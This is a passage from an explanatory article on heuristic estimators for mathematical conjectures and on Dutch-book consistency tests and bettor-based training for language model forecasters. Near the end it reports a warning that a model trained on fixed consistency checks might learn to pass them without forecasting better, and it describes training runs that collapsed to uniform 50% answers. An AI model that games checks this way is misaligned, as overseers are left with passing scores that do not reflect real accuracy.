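But the two events are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. A random number escapes it two times in three, but *x* + 2 escapes it only half the time when *x* is a prime above 3, so its chance falls by a factor of (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, for 7 it is 35/36, and so on. Multiplied together, they give

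2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × ... ≈ 1.32.

| Pairs of twin primes below one million | Number |
|---|---|
| Using 1/ln 1,000,000 for every number | 5,239 |
| Using 1/ln *x* for each number *x* | 6,247 |
| The same, multiplied by 1.32 | 8,248 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as *N* does. A heuristic estimator that treats the pairs as independent should therefore give the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. That probability accounts for chance but not for relations that nobody has noticed. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 if it ignores the fact that one number in each such pair is even.

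### When a new argument overturns the guess

Fermat's last theorem shows how much one argument can change an estimate. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues treat "this number is a sum of two *n*th powers" and "this number is an *n*th power" as independent, and estimate the chance of a solution at 2.8% for *n* = 4 and 0.14% for *n* = 5. Checking small cases and correcting for known relations changes the 2.8% estimate a little at a time.

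For *n* = 3, the method gives a probability of 1 that there is a solution, and predicts about three among numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

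Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Euler conjectured in 1769 that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has no solutions either, but the independence assumption predicts infinitely many, though very sparse, solutions. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking that figure too seriously, because without fixed rules they can't rule out their own bias.

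Writing down the rules is the difficult part. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to meet six conditions:

- its guess for a constant is that constant
- its guess for a sum is the sum of its guesses
- an argument can do whatever a proof can, so a proof that *X* is at least 0 keeps the guess at or above 0
- irrelevant arguments don't change the guess
- repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it
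- it treats quantities as independent unless an argument relates them

They know of no estimator that meets all six. A natural candidate estimates a quantity as the midpoint of the range that a proof establishes for it. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about them. Exactly one of the four combinations "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither" is true, but this estimator gives each of them ½, so the four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

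An estimator that treats every step of a calculation as independent also fails quickly. In the paper's example, a small logic circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 when two of its inner gates disagree. The estimator gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, so it estimates the chance that they disagree as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true chance is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. Tracking how pairs of values vary together helps, but tracking every pair is slow. If an argument selects only some pairs, the estimator can produce a negative average for the square of a real number, which is impossible.

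Even a good estimator won't become more accurate with every argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess less accurate. Someone who chose only misleading arguments could usually push the estimate a long way.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's current prices match its estimates of its future prices. But that theorem holds only in the long run, while a heuristic estimator would have to meet the new condition by design.

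### Track records and structure

Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would raise the price of the twin prime conjecture in response to the calculation above only after arguments of this kind had correctly predicted other results. A heuristic estimator should revise its estimate the first time it is given the argument.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference with prime factors. A number's value is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and their values add up to 40. If she assumes the other numbers behave like her sample, she estimates an average of 40/1,000, or 4%. An estimator that starts from an assumption of independence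 assigns the unchecked values an expected total of zero, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.000004%.

The second answer is much closer here, but in other cases relying on the sample can be right. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs out of 2ⁿ. A reasonable guess is that it nearly always outputs 1. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an estimator whose default guess is an average of zero should still answer 100/2ⁿ until it receives an argument that explains the pattern. The center calls estimators that reason this way "mechanistic".

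Someone who only wants the right number should use both samples and reasoning about the circuit's structure, and Christiano and colleagues agree that a sample is more convincing in such a case. They study structural reasoning separately because they want to know why the circuit behaves as it does, and because sampling is useless for very rare events. If three unrelated conditions each hold for one input in a million, all three hold for about one in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

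The research center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the calculation. The explanation can be at most a constant times as long as the description of the calculation. Given about as much computing time as 1/ε² sampling runs, the estimator must have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of a single run. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the conjecture requires one explanation to work for a range of related questions, chosen at random.

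### Tests on neural networks

The Alignment Research Center reported in 2025 that it had matched sampling on several random problems, including estimating the size of a region bounded by randomly chosen planes in many dimensions. The most detailed results so far are about neural networks with random weights. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. The average output over all possible inputs is a fixed mathematical quantity, but calculating it exactly is usually infeasible.

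Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate this average from the weights alone. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, they approximate the distribution of the numbers inside the network, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks only averages and can be badly wrong. If *z* is a random number with average 0 and variance 1, it estimates the average of *z* × *z* as 0 × 0 = 0. A version that also tracks variances gets the correct answer, 1. Higher-order versions track how groups of three or four numbers vary together, beyond what a bell curve would imply.

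For networks of a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the width of the layers and *K* is the highest order tracked. Wu and colleagues prove that when high accuracy is needed, their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that each layer applies a polynomial instead of replacing negative numbers with zero, but their experiments use the standard version. With layers 256 numbers wide, and for the same number of arithmetic operations, they found:

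| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once the method tracks fourth-order terms |

The method does especially well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the error was below 30%, even though that many samples would usually contain no such event.

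These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations take up most of the running time, although Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less well than the usual method based on samples. They suspect this is because their guarantees apply to random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

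The general method dates from Christiano and colleagues' 2022 paper. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new details are essential to the method's accuracy. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by removing two of these details, which stopped the error from shrinking as the networks got wider. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the competition site AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

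### Finding the explanation

A random network has little structure to explain, so these results don't test the part of the theory that deals with arguments. Trained networks and most interesting mathematical claims do have structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the research center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use advice about structure, and that continued failure on this would be "a huge red flag". Its author also concedes that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", a word its main conjecture depends on.

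Explanations may also be impossible to find after a program has been built. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. An estimator given only the scrambled code would have no structure to use. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to record a neural network's structure as training creates it. Nobody can do this for Goldbach's conjecture, so a person or program has to discover the argument.

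A suitable argument may not always exist. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that whenever a good estimator gives a true statement a probability near zero, some further argument would make the statement plausible. The hardest case they consider is the consistency of set theory. Set theory has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. By default, an estimator would therefore assign a high probability to inconsistency. Mathematicians believe set theory is consistent because they can describe a universe of sets that seems to satisfy the axioms. Christiano and colleagues can't say whether an estimator should accept that description as an argument.

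## Betting consistency as a test and training signal for language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, will give a probability for almost any claim within seconds. It usually answers each question separately, so nothing makes its answers consistent with each other. Several researchers have turned the Dutch book argument into a test of this consistency. They ask a model about related claims, treat its probabilities as betting prices, and calculate how much a bettor would be certain to win from it. They don't need to know which claims are true, so the test also works for claims that nobody can settle yet.

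Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and, in a separate conversation, 50% to its negation. A bettor sells the model one share of each for a total of $1.10 and later pays it $1 for whichever is true. The model loses 10 cents, or 5 cents per share.

### Finding the best Dutch book

With many claims, the best combination of bets is hard to spot by eye, but linear programming can find it. This is a standard method for making a quantity as large as possible when every condition is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for claim *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the number of shares the bettor buys, with a negative number for a sale. For each possible outcome W, let *t*ᵢ(W) be 1 if W makes claim *i* true and 0 otherwise. The method finds the largest guaranteed profit *g* for which

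*s*₁(*t*₁(W) − *p*₁) + ... + *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ(W) − *p*ₙ) ≥ *g* for every possible outcome W.

The bettor may trade at most one share in total, counting both purchases and sales. Without this cap, it could multiply any profit by placing larger bets.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model predicts a stock's return on the next day, measured in units of the stock's usual daily movement:

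| Claim | Model's probability | Bettor's order |
|---|---|---|
| The return is between −1 and 0 | 40.00% | Buy a third of a share |
| The return is between 0 and 1 | 38.33% | Buy a third of a share |
| The return is between −1 and 1 | 81.67% | Sell a third of a share |

The third claim is true exactly when one of the first two is, so the payouts cancel. One full share of each of the first two would cost 78.33 cents in total, and a full share of the third would sell for 81.67 cents. The bettor trades only a third of a share of each, and so keeps about 1.1 cents.

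This figure also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. Raising the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1 makes them consistent, and any correction must change at least one of them by at least 1.1 points. For any set of claims, the figure equals this minimum.

The method needs a list of the possible outcomes. If each day's return falls into one of four ranges, there are four outcomes for one day and 256 for four days, but *n* unrelated claims have 2ⁿ outcomes, so checking a large set of claims in full runs into the same difficulty as LIA's budget checks. Practical tests therefore use small groups of claims whose logical relations the tester already knows.

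### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to models predicting news events. One check compares the probabilities of a claim and its negation. Another requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

Paleka and colleagues measured the profit a trader could make against a market maker that pays log(*p*′) − log(*p*) for raising a claim's price from *p* to *p*′ if the claim turns out true. Under this rule, mismatches near 0 or 100% give a larger guaranteed profit. Probabilities of 60% for a claim and 50% for its negation give a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give about 0.057.

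To measure accuracy, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, written as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They then calculated how closely inconsistency tracked the Brier score across forecasters, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
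|---|---|---|
| "A and B" against A, and B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" against A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

So inconsistency is related to accuracy, but how closely depends heavily on the choice of check. Part of the relation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the combined checks. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that later ones may not follow the trend.

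In one experiment, replacing GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improved consistency on the checks used to adjust them, but it didn't reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

A calculation shows why the gain is so limited. Repairing forecasts of 60% for a claim and 50% for its negation gives 55% and 45%. This reduces the total squared error by only 0.005, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the claim is true and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is false. If the claim is true, the forecast for the claim itself gets worse.

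Training on forecasting can improve consistency indirectly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the same ten checks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after such training. The average guaranteed profit fell by 15%, and by 75% on one check involving "and", but the model became less consistent about negations. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead examines the model's reasoning when two of its forecasts conflict. It reports that this improved both consistency and accuracy, while other ways of correcting the forecasts tended to improve one and worsen the other.

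### Measurements on recent models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave probabilities for 14 claims about the next day, one claim per conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per share for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. All the newer GPT and Claude models were less consistent on this task than GPT-OSS-120B. The Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

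In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's consistency depended strongly on how the questions were worded. When the model received all 14 claims in one question, the guaranteed profit almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks could raise it tenfold, and even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect. Asking about two stocks or several days together also made the model less consistent. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical each time.

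The measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers extract a probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared two methods on Qwen3.8-27B by checking whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 100%. The sum was off by 29 percentage points on average when the researchers used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word, and by 12 points when they asked it to write down a number. For Jev, a commercial system built to return probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 6 points.

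These results raise the question of whether a model has a single probability for a claim. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar treat this as something to test before the laws of probability can apply, because a bet pays out on an event, however the event is worded. They describe consistency as a property of a model's responses and make no claim about its "true" beliefs.

### Training a model against bettors

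*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses bettors both to define what it means for a model to understand a vocabulary and to train models. A bettor of level *k* may trade at most *k* related claims. At level 2, it can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two phrasings. At level 3, it can bet on "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". The model understands the vocabulary to degree (*k*, ε) if no level-*k* bettor can guarantee itself a profit of more than ε per share. For a fixed *k*, a program can check this in polynomial time.

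Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training produces one kind of inconsistency no matter how much data it uses. Suppose two authors each write half the training text and tend to write in different styles, and one asserts φ while the other denies it. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give φ a probability of 70% after a question in the first author's style and 30% after one in the second's. A bettor can then buy a bet that pays $1 if φ is true from the model for 30 cents, sell it back for 70, and keep 40 cents whether or not φ is true.

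Dragonevskiy accepts that answering differently in Russian and English is entirely rational as a prediction of what each author would write. Dragonevskiy objects that a user who switches from Russian to English gives no evidence about φ, yet the training never rewards the model for giving the same answer in both languages.

The first experiment tested four small models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM3-3B. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents for every model. The medians were 2.4, 0.0, 0.01 and 1.9 cents, so by this rule the project should have ended. A later breakdown showed much larger profits when the same claim appeared in Russian and in English, averaging 15 cents for the smallest model and 6 cents for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but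 not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. The project continued because of this breakdown, with new thresholds for each later experiment.

Training then adjusted the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to reduce

task error + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (*p* − *t*)².

The task was to answer yes-or-no questions about facts. The profit came from level-2 bets on negations and on the Russian and English versions. The last term, called the anchor, penalizes the squared error on claims whose truth value *t* is known. Different versions left out different terms. The first two columns of results give the median and the mean guaranteed profit in cents per share:

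| Training | Claim and negation | Russian and English | Facts right | Chained comparisons right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 | 55% | 73% |
| Task only | 28.2 | 11.6 | 83% | 94% |
| Task and bettor | 0.3 | 4.3 | 79% | 70% |
| Task, bettor and anchor | 0.15 | 4.1 | 85% | 91% |
| Task and anchor | 11.8 | 13.7 | not reported | not reported |

Without the anchor, the bettor nearly eliminated inconsistency about negations, but two of the four runs collapsed. Some models moved every probability towards 50%, which is consistent but useless. Others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. With the anchor, eight of ten runs met the stability criterion, and accuracy on facts was about the same as with task training alone.

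The last row shows that the anchor alone did not improve consistency between the languages, so that improvement came from the bettor. The anchor alone did cut the profit on negations by more than half, because it trains the model on the right answer to both a claim and its negation.

The training also improved consistency on some bets it hadn't used. Chains of comparisons became more consistent in all ten runs with the anchor, although Dragonevskiy's theory predicted that level-2 training would leave level-3 consistency unchanged. In the earlier runs without the anchor, the consistency of bets on "A and B" did not change beyond noise.

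As a baseline, Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's answers to the nearest consistent ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of phrasings.

In another experiment, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets in a mix of genuine bets and decoys. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the genuine bets. It trained the model roughly as well as the exact calculation had, although accuracy on chained comparisons was only 74%. The full objective also worked on a second model family, Phi-3.5, where the mean profit on negations fell from 22 cents to 8 cents and accuracy on facts rose from 78% to 82%.

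Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were worse. The profit on negations fell to zero, but one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts, and the improvement between languages narrowly missed its threshold. Four further runs with different values of λ and μ avoided the collapse in accuracy, but four runs are too few to establish a reliable setting. Dragonevskiy also found that almost all of this model's answers were close to 0 or 100% even before training. Some of its apparent consistency therefore came only from confidence, since answering 100% for a claim and 0% for its negation is consistent even when the claim is false.

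Nobody outside the project has reviewed these experiments, and Dragonevskiy kept the dated success criteria privately instead of filing them with a registry. The comparison with and without the bettor is still informative. The evidence suggests that such training can work on small models and prepared questions, but not that it would work on free text or the largest models.

### Consistent answers and calibrated answers

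A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Less obviously, a calibrated model can fail the checks. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) describes a model that predicts an event that happens half the time. The model assigns the event 100% when it happens and 0% when it doesn't, but always assigns 50% to its negation. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities add up to 150% or 50% instead of 100%.

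Kato works out how much miscalibration a tester can prove from inconsistency alone, without knowing any answers. Of the eight combinations of four prediction systems and two data sets, seven went forward to the final test. The test proved miscalibration in all seven, with lower bounds on the average calibration error ranging from 3 to 19 percentage points. A lower bound of zero would mean only that the test hadn't refuted calibration.

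### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

No published study appears to have tested whether language models give calibrated probabilities for unproved mathematical statements. The tests above use stocks, news, everyday facts and classification tasks.

The closest study tested whether a model can predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using calculus. The model chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability for each. Removing those that were already solved or had faulty statements left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

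The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A program that decides what to compute next could use such a ranking even though the probabilities are far too high. The study has no data on probabilities below 50%, because the model excluded those conjectures from the start.

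The probability that a model will settle a conjecture is different from the probability that the conjecture is true. For example, a mathematician may be almost certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true and that she won't prove it.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) contains material for a direct study. The researchers gave 200 conjectures, chosen at random from recent papers, to a series of GPT models ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, of which 84% passed a review by another copy of the model. Nobody asked the models beforehand how likely each conjecture was to be true, and no experts have checked the results.

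Anyone who did ask for probabilities would face two problems. First, some of the counterexamples, such as a graph with a single point, worked only because the paper had left out a condition, so the researchers would have to decide whether a probability was about the conjecture as written or as its author meant it. Second, they could score only the conjectures that somebody had settled, which are probably easier than the rest, so good calibration on them wouldn't show that a model's probability for Goldbach's conjecture was reasonable.

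### How much of logical induction carries over

Dragonevskiy credits logical induction with the idea of judging beliefs by bettors of limited power, but the tests differ from the criterion in several ways:

| | Logical induction | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bettors | Every efficient program | A few patterns of bets, or one trained network |
| Failure | Unlimited profit at limited risk | Any guaranteed profit above a threshold |
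| How truth enters | Proofs rule out worlds | Known answers, if the test or training includes any |
| Support | Theorems about the long run | Measurements on a sample of questions |

The tests are stricter than logical induction in one respect. A logical inductor may price a claim at 60 cents and its negation at 50 cents on any particular day, which would fail the tests.

Consistency checks do much less than logical induction to tie probabilities to the truth. A model that gives 50% to every claim and its negation will always pass the negation check. A logical inductor couldn't keep giving theorems 50%, because proofs eventually correct its prices. The training runs that collapsed had no such correction, and the anchor supplied one for a small set of known facts. Dragonevskiy accepts that "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books" and says consistency is necessary but not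 sufficient for knowledge.

A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues used. They warn that a model trained on a fixed set of such checks might learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world, and they suggest training an opponent to look for checks the model will fail. The learned bettor is a first step toward such an opponent, although it chose only among bets that somebody had prepared.

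Resisting a few bettors is weaker than resisting all efficient ones. Dragonevskiy replies that no limited reasoner can be fully consistent, so consistency has to come in degrees. This is a fair reply about consistency, but the theorems on calibration and on learning from proofs depend on traders that also run calculations, wait for results, and look for patterns in the market's past errors. A bettor that compares two or three probabilities does none of this, so resisting it doesn't guarantee calibration or learning from proofs.

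The long-run theorems don't apply to a finished model. A model that has finished training and gives the same answer to the same question every day is a market whose prices never change, and Appel's result shows that some efficient trader exploits every such market. A series of models, one for each day and each retrained on the latest theorems, would be a closer match. To be a logical inductor, the series would have to avoid exploitation by traders with ever more computing time, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that.
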